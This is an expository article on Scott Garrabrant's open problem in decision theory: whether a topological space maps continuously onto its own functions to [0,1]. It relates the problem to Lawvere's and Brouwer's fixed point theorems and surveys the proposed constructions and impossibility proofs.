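# Scott Garrabrant's "Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory": is there a space that maps continuously onto its own functions to [0,1]?

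## The question and the two fixed point theorems behind it

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted "Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory" online on 31 March 2017. Garrabrant asked whether some topological space X has a continuous surjection onto [0,1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to the unit interval. MIRI works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, and the question grew out of an attempt to describe agents that can observe one another. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, republished the post on 29 November 2018 in a sequence on fixed points.

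A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x. Two theorems about fixed points are behind the question. Lawvere's underlies the diagonal arguments of logic, and Brouwer's belongs to topology. The space Garrabrant describes would model agents that observe one another, and it would make the simplest case of Brouwer's theorem a corollary of Lawvere's. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2018) thanks Qiaochu Yuan for pointing out the link to Lawvere's theorem and for asking the same question about three years earlier. Garrabrant thinks a positive answer would be valuable for decision theory, and a negative answer would help mostly by showing how close to a positive one we can get.

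### Spaces whose points are functions

A topological space is a set together with a choice of which subsets count as open. The open sets describe nearness without using distances. On the real line, they are the unions of open intervals. A map between two spaces is continuous if, for every open set in the target, the points that the map sends into it form an open set. For functions on the line, this agrees with the usual idea that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. On [0,1], 1 − x is continuous, but a step function that jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2 is not. A surjection is a map that reaches every point of its target. For example, x² is a surjection from [0,1] to [0,1], but x/2 is not.

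In a function space, each point is a whole function. If X consists of two separate points, a function from X to [0,1] is a pair of numbers, so [0,1]^X is a square, and two points cannot map onto a square. If X is the interval [0,1], each point of [0,1]^X is a continuous curve, and two curves are close when their heights are close everywhere. There are exactly as many of these curves as points in [0,1], because the values of a continuous function at the rational numbers determine the rest of it. So counting points does not show that X is always too small to map onto its function space.

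### Agents that observe agents

In the model behind the question, an agent makes an observation and then takes one of two actions, A or B. It may randomize, so its output is the probability of taking action A, a number in [0,1]. Its policy is a continuous function from the space Y of possible observations to [0,1], and [0,1]^Y is the space of all possible policies. A map f from the space X of all agents to [0,1]^Y takes each agent to its policy.

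Now suppose an agent observes one other agent and nothing else. The space of observations is then the space of agents, so Y = X and f goes from X to [0,1]^X. The number f(x)(y) is the probability that agent x takes action A on observing agent y. An agent can observe a copy of itself, and most of the mathematics that follows uses these self-responses f(x)(x).

Garrabrant wants f to be surjective, so that every continuous policy is carried out by some agent, and continuous, so that a small change in an agent makes a small change in its policy. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. If the space has a single agent, who always plays A with probability 1/2, then f is continuous but misses every other policy. For X = [0,1], the counting argument above gives a surjection, but it may put agents with very different policies next to each other. Then a natural rule like "do to y whatever y does to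 itself", which is the function y ↦ f(y)(y), can be discontinuous, in which case it isn't a policy. Garrabrant stresses a similar reason for requiring continuity, which is that agents respond to other agents, and any continuous function of another agent's policy should also be a continuous function of that agent.

Requiring policies to be continuous rules out some best responses. A comment under *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* brings up Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Against an opponent who shows heads with a fixed probability p, the matching player should always show heads when p is above 1/2 and always show tails when it is below. If p can pass through 1/2 as the opponent varies continuously within X, the best response is discontinuous, so no agent in X can play it. A continuous policy can still raise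 its probability of showing heads from 0 to 1 over a narrow interval around p = 1/2, where the choice hardly affects the payoff. Agents in X could therefore play the game almost perfectly, but they could not always play the exact best response.

### The exact problem

The original wording asks for a topological space X "in some convenient category of topological spaces". The phrase is there because [0,1]^X is at first only a set of functions, and continuity of a map into it is undefined until we specify which sets of functions are open. If the only open sets are the empty set and all of [0,1]^X, then every map into it is continuous, and X = [0,1] trivially works because it has as many points as there are continuous functions from [0,1] to itself. If there are too many open sets, hardly any map into [0,1]^X is continuous.

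The right topology lies between these, and it does not always exist. Escardó and Heckmann, in *On Topologies for General Function Spaces*, call a space X exponentiable if, for every space Y, the set of continuous functions from X to Y has a suitable topology. A topology is suitable if, for every space A, the continuous maps A × X → Y correspond exactly to the continuous maps from A into the function space. There is at most one such topology, and it makes evaluation, which takes a function and a point and returns the function's value there, continuous.

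Their note gives an elementary proof of the known criterion for when this works: X must be core-compact. This means that every open set V around a point contains an open set U around that point such that any family of open sets covering V has finitely many members that cover U. For Hausdorff spaces, in which any two distinct points have non-overlapping open sets around them, core-compactness is equivalent to local compactness, which means that every point has arbitrarily small compact neighbourhoods. (A set is compact if every family of open sets that covers it has a finite subfamily that also covers it. On the line, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones.) When X is Hausdorff and locally compact, the topology is the compact-open topology, generated by the sets of all functions that map a given compact set into a given open set.

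The real line passes this test. The rational numbers are the standard example of a space that fails it, since any neighbourhood of a rational contains sequences that converge to an irrational number and so have no limit inside the space. Topologists often avoid the difficulty by working in a convenient category, a restricted class of spaces in which function spaces always exist and behave well. The mathematics wiki nLab gives the compactly generated spaces as an example. Garrabrant's parenthetical remark leaves the choice of category open.

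The problem can also be stated without a topology on functions. We then need a space X and a map h, continuous from X × X to [0,1], that together meet one condition: whichever continuous g from X to [0,1] we pick, some point p of X satisfies h(p, x) = g(x) at every x. We can picture h as a table with a row and a column for each agent, where the entry in row x and column y is the probability that x takes action A on observing y. Every continuous function from X to [0,1] must appear as a row. For exponentiable X this is the same problem as before, with h(x, y) = f(x)(y), by the correspondence in Escardó and Heckmann's definition when the space A in that definition is X. This version also makes sense for spaces such as the rationals, where [0,1]^X has no suitable topology.

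### Lawvere's theorem

William Lawvere published his fixed point theorem in 1969. It holds in any cartesian closed category, which is roughly a system of objects and maps that has products and function spaces. The category of sets is cartesian closed, and so is each convenient category of spaces, but the category of all topological spaces is not. Higuchi (2026) therefore warns in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that anyone who applies the theorem to topology has to specify the spaces and the function-space topology.

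The theorem is that if some map f from X to Y^X reaches every map from X to Y, then every map g from Y to itself has a fixed point. The proof takes three lines.

1. Given g, define q(x) = g(f(x)(x)). This is a map from X to Y.
2. Since f reaches every such map, choose p in X with f(p) = q.
3. Evaluate both sides at p. Then f(p)(p) = q(p) = g(f(p)(p)), so the point f(p)(p) is a fixed point of g.

In the table, we apply g to each diagonal entry, find the row that lists the results, and look at where that row crosses the diagonal. Higuchi observes that for any given g the proof uses only this row. The proof also works directly with the map h, because nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* includes a version that needs products but no function spaces.

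Lawvere's theorem implies Cantor's theorem, that no set A has a surjection onto the set of its subsets. Each subset of A corresponds to a function from A to {0, 1} that is 1 on the subset's members and 0 elsewhere, so a surjection onto the subsets would give a surjection from A to {0,1}^A. By Lawvere's theorem, every map from {0, 1} to itself would then have a fixed point, but the map that swaps 0 and 1 has none. For example, if A has two elements, a map from A to {0,1}^A can be written as a table with one row for each element. If the rows are 0, 1 and 1, 0, the diagonal is 0, 0, and swapping its entries gives 1, 1, which is not a row.

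Used this way, the theorem only proves that things are impossible, and for plain sets it can do nothing more. Higuchi shows that a table of the required kind exists in the category of sets only if A is nonempty and Y has exactly one element. If Y has two or more elements, some function from Y to itself moves every point. In categories with fewer maps, the hypothesis can hold in interesting cases. Mathematics and Computation's *On a proof of Cantor's theorem* (2007) gives an example from computability theory. Programs list all the sets whose members a computer can enumerate, so Lawvere's theorem gives fixed points for operations on those sets.

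The surjection has to be exact. If a space of agents only comes arbitrarily close to every policy, no fixed point theorem follows. nLab gives a counterexample with the circle as the target. Let X be the natural numbers, each isolated from the rest, so that a function from X to the circle is an infinite sequence of points on the circle. Some countable list of such sequences comes arbitrarily close to all of them, yet a rotation of the circle has no fixed point. The same construction works with [0,1] in place of the circle, so the approximate version of Garrabrant's problem has an easy positive answer, at least if close means close at any finite number of agents.

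Garrabrant groups several results around Lawvere's theorem, including the diagonal lemma, which supplies sentences that refer to themselves, and the existence of quines, programs that print their own source code. Logicians use these to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem, according to which a formal theory that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S. Löb's theorem matters to decision theory because it applies to programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. If each of two programs cooperates on finding a proof that the other will cooperate, Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate, even though their conditions seem circular.

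### Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer's fixed point theorem is that every continuous map from a closed ball in finite-dimensional Euclidean space to itself has a fixed point. For instance, rotating a disc about its centre leaves the centre where it is. The general proof takes some work, but the proof is short in one dimension, where the ball is an interval.

Let g be a continuous map from [0,1] to itself. The difference g(x) − x is continuous, at least 0 at x = 0, and at most 0 at x = 1. By the intermediate value theorem, it equals 0 at some x, and there g(x) = x. Continuity is necessary, because the step function that equals 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 onwards maps [0,1] to itself and has no fixed point.

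The two proofs have little in common. Lawvere's gives a formula for the fixed point, f(p)(p), while the intermediate value argument shows only that one exists in [0,1]. The theorems also have different uses. Garrabrant groups Brouwer's theorem with Kakutani's theorem, which extends it to set-valued functions, the Poincaré–Miranda theorem and the intermediate value theorem. Researchers use this family to prove the existence of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others'. They also use it to construct logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, and reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

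The split is awkward for decision theory because both families deal with the same loop. One agent's choice depends on a second agent's choice, which depends on the first one's. A diagonal argument resolves this loop for programs that reason by proof, and a topological argument resolves it for players in a game.

### How a yes would join the two

If X has a continuous surjection f onto [0,1]^X, then Lawvere's proof with Y = [0,1] shows that every continuous g from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. The function q(x) = g(f(x)(x)) is continuous, so it is the policy f(p) of some agent p, and f(p)(p) is a fixed point of g. This is the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem, derived without the intermediate value theorem. The fixed point is what p does when it meets itself, since p's policy is to apply g to the observed agent's response to itself.

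The hope is older than Garrabrant's post or Yuan's question. Mathematics and Computation proposed it in 2007 with the real line as X, and added that such a surjection would also give the fixed point property for every cube [0,1]^n, because a space-filling curve maps the line onto n-dimensional space, where the n coordinates of a point pick out n functions at once. A reader doubted in the comments that the surjection exists, and the reply was "Yes, of course it is", meaning that the premise is false. The post measured the distance between two functions by their largest difference anywhere on the line. For each set of whole numbers, there is a continuous function that equals 1 on that set and 0 at all other whole numbers. This gives uncountably many functions at distance 1 from one another, and a continuous image of the line cannot contain uncountably many points spaced that way.

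Garrabrant's question allows any space X, so the failure of the line does not settle it. He needs only functions to the interval, because the probability of taking an action is a single number. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, starts with a more ambitious hope, that a single space A has, for every closed ball, a continuous surjection onto the functions from A to that ball. Such a space would yield Brouwer's theorem in every dimension.

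### Why Cantor's argument does not give a no

Garrabrant reports that people often first guess that no such X exists, because Cantor's argument seems to forbid it. The agents make it easy to see where that argument fails. Suppose for now that agents cannot randomize. An agent with the contrarian policy responds to any agent y by doing the opposite of what y does on observing itself. If some agent p has this policy, then on observing itself p does the opposite of what it does, which is impossible. So no space of deterministic agents contains every policy.

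Once agents can randomize, the contrarian policy becomes "take action A with probability 1 − f(y)(y)". An agent p with this policy satisfies f(p)(p) = 1 − f(p)(p), so f(p)(p) = 1/2, and it takes action A with probability 1/2 when it meets itself. Getting a contradiction would require replacing 1 − t with a continuous function from [0,1] to itself that has no fixed point, and Brouwer's theorem shows that no such function exists. The step function from the previous section has no fixed point, but applying it to f(y)(y) in general gives a discontinuous function of y, and f only has to reach the continuous ones. In a discrete space, where every point is isolated, every function is continuous, so Cantor's argument with the step function rules the space out.

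The same reasoning gives a test for any attempt to build X, which is to check whether the construction would also work with the circle in place of the interval. A rotation of the circle is continuous and has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem no space has a continuous surjection onto its own functions to the circle. Any construction that would also work for the circle is therefore wrong, and a correct one has to use a property that the interval has and the circle lacks. Garrabrant at first wanted the surjection to be a homeomorphism, which is a continuous one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is also continuous, but Sam Eisenstat proved that this is impossible.

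Cantor's argument may not rule out such a space, but that is far from showing that one exists. Trimble's *Cantor's theorem for posets* covers a parallel case, with posets (sets with a partial order) in place of spaces and order-preserving maps in place of continuous ones. Noson Yanofsky had wondered whether the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a fixed point theorem for ordered sets, might follow from Lawvere's, much as Garrabrant later wondered about Brouwer's. Suppose the target is {0, 1} with 0 below 1. Swapping 0 and 1 does not preserve the order, and the three maps from {0, 1} to itself that do preserve it all have fixed points. Lawvere's theorem therefore does not rule out an order-preserving surjection from a poset Y onto the order-preserving maps from Y to {0, 1}. Counting does not rule one out either, since the natural numbers in their usual order have only countably many such maps. Trimble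 nevertheless proves that no poset has such a surjection, using a different and less obvious diagonal argument.

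## The case that such a space can be built

Most attempts to build such a space appeared in the comments under Garrabrant's post, and many were only sketches. Two short tests are enough to judge all of them.

### Two tests

The circle test is Garrabrant's rule that a correct construction can't work equally well with the circle as the target. Because the rule applies to methods, we can use it even on a half-finished proposal, by checking which step depends on the target being the interval.

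The diagonal test applies to topological spaces. Suppose f is a continuous surjection from X onto [0,1]^X, and let d(x) = f(x)(x) be the diagonal map, which gives each agent's response to itself. Since evaluation is continuous, so is d. Take any continuous function φ from X to [0,1]. Because f is onto, φ is the policy of some agent p in X, so φ(p) = f(p)(p) = d(p). Every continuous function from X to [0,1] therefore agrees with d somewhere, so finding one that differs from d at every point would show that f is not onto.

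Some spaces pass this test. If X = [0,1] and d(x) = x, Brouwer's theorem implies that every continuous φ equals d at some agent. In general, the natural way to avoid d is to set φ to 1 where d is below 1/2 and to 0 where d is at least 1/2. This φ never equals d, but it usually isn't continuous, because it jumps at agents where d passes through 1/2.

If X has enough gaps, we can move the jump into a gap. Suppose X is compact and Hausdorff, and every open set in X is a union of sets that are both closed and open. The Cantor set is the standard example. The set {d ≤ 0.4} is closed, hence compact, and it lies inside the open set {d < 0.6}. Each of its points has a closed-and-open neighbourhood inside {d < 0.6}, and finitely many of these cover {d ≤ 0.4}. Their union C is closed and open, contains {d ≤ 0.4} and misses {d ≥ 0.6}.

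Let φ be 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. This function is continuous because C is both closed and open. Since d is below 0.6 on C and above 0.4 elsewhere, φ and d differ at every point, so no such space X solves the problem.

In fact φ stays more than 0.4 away from d at every agent, so f also misses every continuous function that is within 0.4 of φ everywhere. A space like the Cantor set therefore can't come uniformly close to a solution, although it can easily come close at any finite number of agents.

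### A reduction to self-maps, and domain theory

A commenter named Marcello, reporting discussions with Garrabrant and others, reduced the problem to a more familiar-looking one. It would be enough to find a space X that has [0,1] as a retract and a continuous surjection F from X onto X^X, the space of continuous maps from X to itself. The retract condition means there are continuous maps s from [0,1] to X and r from X to [0,1] with r(s(t)) = t for every t, so X contains a copy of the interval and r collapses X onto it.

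Let f(x) be the function r∘F(x), which applies F(x) first and then r. Given any continuous q from X to [0,1], the composite s∘q is a continuous map from X to itself, so F(x) = s∘q for some x. Then f(x) = r∘s∘q = q, so f is onto.

This argument passes the circle test, even though it uses no special property of the interval, because its hypotheses can't hold for the circle. By Lawvere's theorem, every continuous map from X to itself has a fixed point. If the circle were a retract of X and g were a nontrivial rotation, then s∘g∘r would have a fixed point x, and r(x) would be a fixed point of g, but g has none. The reduction is sound, and the remaining difficulty is finding X.

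Domain theory already supplies half of what such a space needs. Jessica Taylor, crediting Yuan, suggested looking at this field, which studies ordered spaces in which a higher point carries more information. nLab's *reflexive object* recounts how Dana Scott used such spaces to model the lambda calculus, a formal language in which every expression can act as a function on every other. Scott's first model starts from a lattice, repeatedly passes to the space of continuous self-maps, and takes a limit. The limit is homeomorphic to its own space of continuous self-maps.

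Scott later gave a more concrete model, and Higuchi works through a version of it. The points are the sets of natural numbers. Each instruction of the form "once the input contains the finite set u, output n" has a code number, so a set of numbers also serves as a list of instructions. In Higuchi's coding, 14 means "always output 4", and 98 means "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} therefore turns the input {1} into {4} and the input {1, 2} into {4, 7}. A map is continuous here if adding to the input never removes an output and each output depends on only a finite part of the input. We can write any such map as a list of instructions, so this space maps continuously onto its own self-maps.

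By Marcello's reduction, the answer is now yes for some targets. One is the target with two points, ∅ and {0}, where ∅ is below {0}. It is a retract of Scott's space, by the map that keeps 0 if the input contains it and discards everything else, so Scott's space maps onto its continuous functions to this target. Trimble proved, however, that no poset maps onto its order-preserving functions to the same target. The answers differ because an order-preserving function can require infinitely many elements in its input before it gives {0}, for example every natural number, and Scott's continuity forbids that.

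The interval, however, is not a retract of Scott's space. In the topology of a domain, an open set that contains a point also contains everything above it. The empty set lies below every other point, so the only open set that contains it is the whole space. Let r be a continuous map from Scott's space to [0,1], and suppose r(b) differs from r(∅) for some point b. Choose an open set V that contains r(∅) but not r(b). The points that r sends into V form an open set containing ∅, so they make up the whole space. Then r(b) lies in V, which is a contradiction. So r is constant, and r∘s can't be the identity on [0,1].

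The same argument works for any domain with a least element and any Hausdorff target. If X is such a domain, every policy is constant, so [0,1]^X is a copy of [0,1], and X cannot map continuously onto it.

Removing the least element does not help. Whenever x lies below y, the argument with V and W gives r(x) = r(y), so r is constant on any piece of the domain whose points are linked by chains of comparisons. Each such piece is open and closed. Since [0,1] is connected, s maps it into a single piece, so r∘s is again constant.

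The least element also gives these domains their fixed points. For example, one map on sets of natural numbers adds 1 to every number in a set and then puts in 0. Applying it repeatedly, starting from ∅, gives {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and so on. The union of these sets is the set of all natural numbers, which is a fixed point of the map. The interval has no element that stands for having no information yet, so this method has no starting point there.

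Marcello also hoped to adapt a construction from the theory of ordered sets. In 1984 Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela published a converse of Lawvere's theorem for certain posets, and by Marcello's account they mentioned the case of [0,1] as an unsolved problem. Marcello warned, however, that their construction relies on a different notion of continuity.

### Armstrong's subsets of the line

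Stuart Armstrong looked for X inside the interval [0,1]. A space-filling curve can map [0,1] continuously onto an infinite-dimensional cube that has one coordinate for each rational number in [0,1]. Each point of this cube is a function from those rationals to [0,1], so the curve assigns such a function to each t in [0,1]. Let Y be the set of t whose function extends to a continuous function on all of [0,1].

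Y has enough points to index every continuous function on [0,1], but there are more continuous functions on Y, because a continuous function on Y can jump wherever a point of [0,1] is missing. If we add points to Y, the larger set indexes more functions, but fewer functions remain continuous on it. Armstrong hoped that for some X between Y and [0,1], the functions indexed by the points of X would be exactly the continuous functions on X.

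Donald Hobson objected that the theorem on space-filling curves requires a compact space and the cube is not compact. The comments under Garrabrant's post resolve the objection. Hobson was thinking of the box topology, in which an open set may restrict every coordinate at once, while Armstrong was using the product topology, in which an open set restricts only finitely many. The cube is compact in the product topology, so the curve exists.

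But the product topology also makes the plan fail, because two functions can be close at any finite number of rationals and still differ greatly elsewhere. Let h(t, y) be the value at y of the function that t names, and let x₁, x₂, … be points of X that converge to a different point x of X. For each n, let f_n be a continuous function that rises to 1 at x_n and is 0 outside a short interval around x_n, with x outside that interval. If the intervals shrink quickly enough, f_n is eventually 0 at each rational. The curve reaches f_n at some t_n, and a subsequence of these t_n converges to some t that names the zero function. Along that subsequence h(t_n, x_n) = 1, but h(t, x) = 0, so h is not continuous for any X between Y and [0,1].

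The circle test also counts against the plan, because a space-filling curve can reach every point of an infinite product of circles too. The plan doesn't explain why the two collections should coincide for the interval but not for the circle.

Armstrong's other proposal for X was the real line without the natural numbers, which is a countable collection of separate open intervals. Armstrong suggested placing [0,1]^X inside an infinite-dimensional cube, adding its limit points to make it compact, and running a space-filling curve from [0,1] onto the result. The curve sends part of [0,1] into [0,1]^X itself. If that part consisted of countably many points and intervals, a different open interval of X could map onto each one, and X would map onto [0,1]^X.

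Armstrong acknowledged that he only hoped several of these steps were true. They all look just as plausible when the target is the circle instead of [0,1], so at least one had to be false. Armstrong withdrew the proposal and in January 2019 published a proof that no countable union of manifolds can serve as X.

### McCallum's set with two topologies

Rupert McCallum made the most detailed attempt, announcing in the comments in 2020 that a very large space, here called A′, solves the problem. Its points are strings of 0s and 1s whose positions run through ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. There are uncountably many positions, but each has only countably many before it. Each basic open set consists of all strings that begin with a given countable string.

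Alex Mennen pointed out a problem, and McCallum then replaced the claim with a weaker one that uses two topologies. The diagonal test shows that A′ alone can't work. In A′, the intersection of countably many open sets is open, because countably many conditions, each on a countable beginning, together restrict only a countable beginning. If d is continuous, the set {d ≥ 1/2} is open because it is the intersection of the open sets {d > 1/2 − 1/n}, and {d < 1/2} is open by continuity. The function that is 1 where d < 1/2 and 0 elsewhere is therefore continuous on A′, and it differs from d at every point.

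The repaired version puts a second topology on the same strings, giving a space A″ in which a basic open set restricts only finitely many positions. Every open set of A″ is also open in A′, so the topology of A′ is finer. McCallum looks for a continuous surjection f from A′ to Y^A″, the continuous functions from A″ to a target Y, where Y can be a closed ball of any dimension. In terms of agents, two agents that look almost the same to an observer may have very different policies.

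Such a surjection is easy to find. A continuous function from A″ to Y depends on only countably many positions, and there are no more such functions than infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. We can therefore assign a function to each infinite sequence so that every function is used, and define f(x) as the function assigned to the first infinite stretch of x. The strings that share a given first stretch form an open set in A′, so f is continuous. The same construction works for the circle, so the surjection alone isn't enough to prove that anything has a fixed point.

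For a map g from Y to itself, Lawvere's proof needs a string whose policy is q(x) = g(f(x)(x)). But f maps only to functions that are continuous on A″, and the diagonal map d(x) = f(x)(x) may be continuous only on A′. McCallum's generalisation of Lawvere's theorem, Theorem 1.1 in the paper, therefore adds the hypothesis that any map to Y that depends continuously on the pair (f(x), x), with x taken as a point of A″, is continuous on A″. The diagonal map is one of these, so q is continuous on A″ and the usual proof works. Higuchi calls this hypothesis a descent condition and notes that a continuous surjection does not guarantee it.

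The condition matters for the agents too. Without it, "do to y whatever y does to itself" may not be a continuous policy.

McCallum claims in Theorem 2.1 that, for each Y in a class that includes every closed ball, some surjection from A′ to Y^A″ meets the condition. The diagonal test shows that this is false for Y = [0,1]. If a surjection f met the condition, d would be continuous on A″. A″ is a product of two-point spaces, so it is compact and Hausdorff and has a basis of closed-and-open sets. Some continuous φ on A″ would therefore differ from d at every point. But f is onto, so φ = f(p) for some p, and then φ(p) = d(p), a contradiction. Theorem 1.1 is still a valid implication, but its hypotheses cannot be satisfied with A″ and [0,1].

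The circle test leads to the same conclusion. McCallum requires Y to be compact, to have a sufficiently uniform metric, and to be contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. The circle meets every requirement except contractibility. McCallum uses contractibility to show that a certain limit of continuous functions is continuous. That step does not need it, because McCallum also requires the functions to converge uniformly, and a uniform limit of continuous functions is always continuous. Without contractibility, the rest of the argument would also apply to the circle and imply that every rotation has a fixed point, which is false.

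The error appears to be in how McCallum restates the descent condition. The restated version, which McCallum also gives in the May 2020 post *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, requires that for every open subset U of Y, the strings x for which the function f(x) takes a value in U at some point form an open set in both topologies. McCallum writes that a way to meet this requirement "easily follows from the details already given". The requirement is easy to meet, but Lawvere's proof needs control over the value of f(x) at x itself.

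We can meet the restated condition by building f(x) from two infinite stretches of x. The first stretch determines a nonempty closed subset of Y. It can do so continuously and still reach every such subset, because the nonempty closed subsets of a compact metric space form a compact metric space, and the Cantor set maps continuously onto any nonempty compact metric space. The second stretch then determines f(x), which can be any continuous function from A″ to Y whose set of values is exactly that subset. The resulting f is onto and continuous on A′. Whether f(x) takes a value in U depends only on the first stretch, in a way that is continuous even on A″. This construction works when Y is the circle, so the restated condition can't imply that every map from Y to itself has a fixed point.

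## The case that no such space exists

Several commenters under Garrabrant's post tried to rule out whole classes of spaces, rather than one space at a time as failed constructions do. McCallum claimed a proof that no space has the required map.

### No continuous choice of agents

Sam Eisenstat's result applies to any space X, but it rules out only a homeomorphism between X and [0,1]^X, not every continuous map from X onto [0,1]^X. Garrabrant explains that such a homeomorphism would turn Lawvere's proof into a continuous rule for finding fixed points, and no such rule exists.

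Suppose f is a continuous map from X to [0,1]^X, and s is a continuous map from [0,1]^X to X such that f(s(φ)) = φ for every policy φ. The map s picks one agent for each policy, so that similar policies get similar agents. If f is a homeomorphism, its inverse is such a map, but the argument requires only that s exists.

Let d(x) = f(x)(x) be the diagonal map, and let g be a continuous map from [0,1] to itself. Lawvere's proof uses an agent whose policy is g∘d, and s(g∘d) is such an agent. So the number Φ(g) = d(s(g∘d)) is a fixed point of g. Each step depends continuously on g, so a small enough change in g makes only a small change in Φ(g).

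The following family of maps shows that Φ cannot exist. For t between −1/3 and 1/3, let

g_t(x) = median(1/3, x, 2/3) + t.

When t = 0, every point from 1/3 to 2/3 is a fixed point. When t > 0, the only fixed point is 2/3 + t, and when t < 0, it is 1/3 + t. Therefore Φ(g_t) approaches 2/3 as t falls to 0 and 1/3 as t rises to 0. Continuity would require Φ(g_0) to equal both limits.

Szymik (2012), in *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property*, uses a close relative of this family to prove more generally that no convex set with more than one point in a Banach space (a complete normed vector space) allows a continuous choice of fixed points. Eisenstat's argument therefore also works when the target is a closed ball of any positive dimension. Fixed points can be chosen continuously for maps that multiply all distances by at most a fixed K < 1, because each has a single fixed point,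 which moves by at most 1/(1 − K) times the change in the map. In Scott's domains, the least fixed point also varies continuously with the map.

A continuous surjection need not have a continuous right inverse s. For example, wrapping [0,1] once around the circle is a continuous surjection, but no continuous map sends every point of the circle back to a point of [0,1] that wraps onto it. Eisenstat's result therefore does not rule out a space where some similar policies belong only to very different agents.

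Armstrong wondered whether any solution could be refined into a homeomorphism. His idea was to identify agents that have the same policy, keep only the agents whose policies treat identified agents alike, and repeat, possibly transfinitely many times. Alex Mennen replied that this would at best give a continuous one-to-one correspondence, whose inverse might still be discontinuous.

### Compact spaces

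No compact Hausdorff space X maps continuously onto [0,1]^X. A continuous image of a compact space is compact, so it is enough to show that [0,1]^X is not compact.

For X = [0,1], the functions x, x², x³, and so on converge pointwise to a function that is 0 at every x below 1 and 1 at x = 1. This limit is discontinuous, and a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous, so no subsequence converges in [0,1]^X. Every sequence in a compact metric space has a convergent subsequence, so [0,1]^X is not compact.

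Any infinite compact Hausdorff space X contains infinitely many non-overlapping open sets. For each set, some continuous function reaches 1 inside it and is 0 outside it. Any two of these functions are at distance 1 from each other, so again [0,1]^X is not compact. A finite X has too few points to map onto [0,1]^X.

This argument uses no fixed points and also works for the circle. It shows only that X is too small, so a larger space might still work.

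### Metric spaces and limited precision

David Simmons approached the problem through uniform continuity. A function on a metric space is uniformly continuous if, for each allowed error in the output, one level of input precision is enough everywhere in the space. On the real line, x² is continuous but not uniformly continuous, because the same output error requires ever finer input precision as x grows.

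Simmons's proofs went through several corrections in the comments, and Mennen then collected them as three theorems. They concern the table h(x, y) of agents' responses to one another. In each case, no table of the stated kind contains every function of the same kind as a row:

1. X is a metric space, and the functions are uniformly continuous.
2. X is a metric space, and the functions are uniformly continuous on each bounded set.
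3. X is a locally compact Polish space, and the functions are continuous. (A space is Polish if it has a countable dense subset and some metric that gives its topology makes it complete.)

The first theorem has a short proof. If h is uniformly continuous, there is a distance δ such that no agent's response changes by more than 1/2 between two observed agents closer than δ. Suppose X contains distinct points x and y closer than δ. Take the function that rises in proportion to the distance from y, reaches 1 at the distance of x, and stays at 1 beyond that. It is uniformly continuous, but it equals 0 at y and 1 at x, so it is not a row. If X contains no such pair, every function on X is uniformly continuous, and Cantor's argument applies.

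The second theorem is harder because agents farther from a fixed starting agent may respond with finer precision. Suppose X is the real line and, for every positive integer n, the policy of any agent in [−n, n] changes between two points of [0,1] by at most n times the distance between them. The function min(1, √|x|) rises by 1/(2n) between 0 and 1/(4n²), but the policy of an agent in [−n, n] can rise by at most 1/(4n) there. Since every agent lies in some [−n, n], no agent has this function as its policy.

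Simmons does the same in general. For each n, the agents within distance n of the starting agent share some precision limit, so Simmons can pick two points x_n and y_n so close together that each of these agents' responses to them differ by at most 2⁻ⁿ. All the pairs lie in one bounded set. (If no bounded set contains such pairs, Cantor's argument applies again.) Simmons then builds a uniformly continuous g that differs by more than 2⁻ⁿ on every pair. Every agent lies within distance n of the starting agent once n is large enough, so g is not its policy. Mennen's write-up uses a single precision limit for the agents in one bounded set, which rules out only those agents. Simmons's version in the thread rules out every agent because the set of agents grows with n.

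The third theorem follows from the second by changing the metric. On a locally compact Polish space, Simmons constructs a metric with the same open sets in which every closed bounded set is compact. For the open interval (0, 1), adding |u(x) − u(y)| to the distance between x and y, where u(x) = 1/x + 1/(1 − x), makes both ends infinitely far away. A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so under the new metric the continuous functions are exactly those that are uniformly continuous on bounded sets, and the second theorem applies.

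### Whether policies should be uniformly continuous

Simmons thought uniform continuity was the right requirement from the start, because an agent has limited resources for telling inputs apart. The required input precision measures those resources, and a more capable agent can react to finer differences. On this view, the theorems hold because no single precision limit covers every policy.

In the same thread, Simmons asked what happens if the precision limit is fixed in advance. On a compact metric space, the functions that obey a fixed limit form a compact space, so the Cantor set maps continuously onto them. If X is the Cantor set, it can therefore contain an agent for every policy within the limit, but only if we tell agents apart much more finely than the policies do. If agents are infinite strings of 0s and 1s, there are 2^(2ⁿ) deterministic policies that depend only on the first n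 digits of the observed agent, so specifying one takes at least 2ⁿ digits of the agent that has it. For n = 30, that is more than a billion digits. Simmons concluded that such a table is not feasible to implement.

Mennen agreed that if an agent must compute its response to any desired precision with resources that do not depend on the input, its policy must be uniformly continuous, but thought ordinary continuity was closer to computability in general. A constant function with an uncomputable value is uniformly continuous but not computable, while sin(1/x) on (0, 1] is computable but not uniformly continuous. Every continuous function is computable given some oracle, and changing the metric in a computable way can change which functions are uniformly continuous but not which are computable.

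Simmons answered that uniform continuity gives an algorithm if we can already compute both the function on a dense set of points and the precision it needs. Mennen pointed out that this precision can vary from point to point, as long as it is computable.

I think Mennen is right about the original problem. The short proof of the first theorem works only if all agents share one precision limit, and Garrabrant's continuity requirement doesn't impose one. Simmons's version is still a reasonable model of agents with a fixed budget, and no such space exists for them.

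### Countable unions of compact sets

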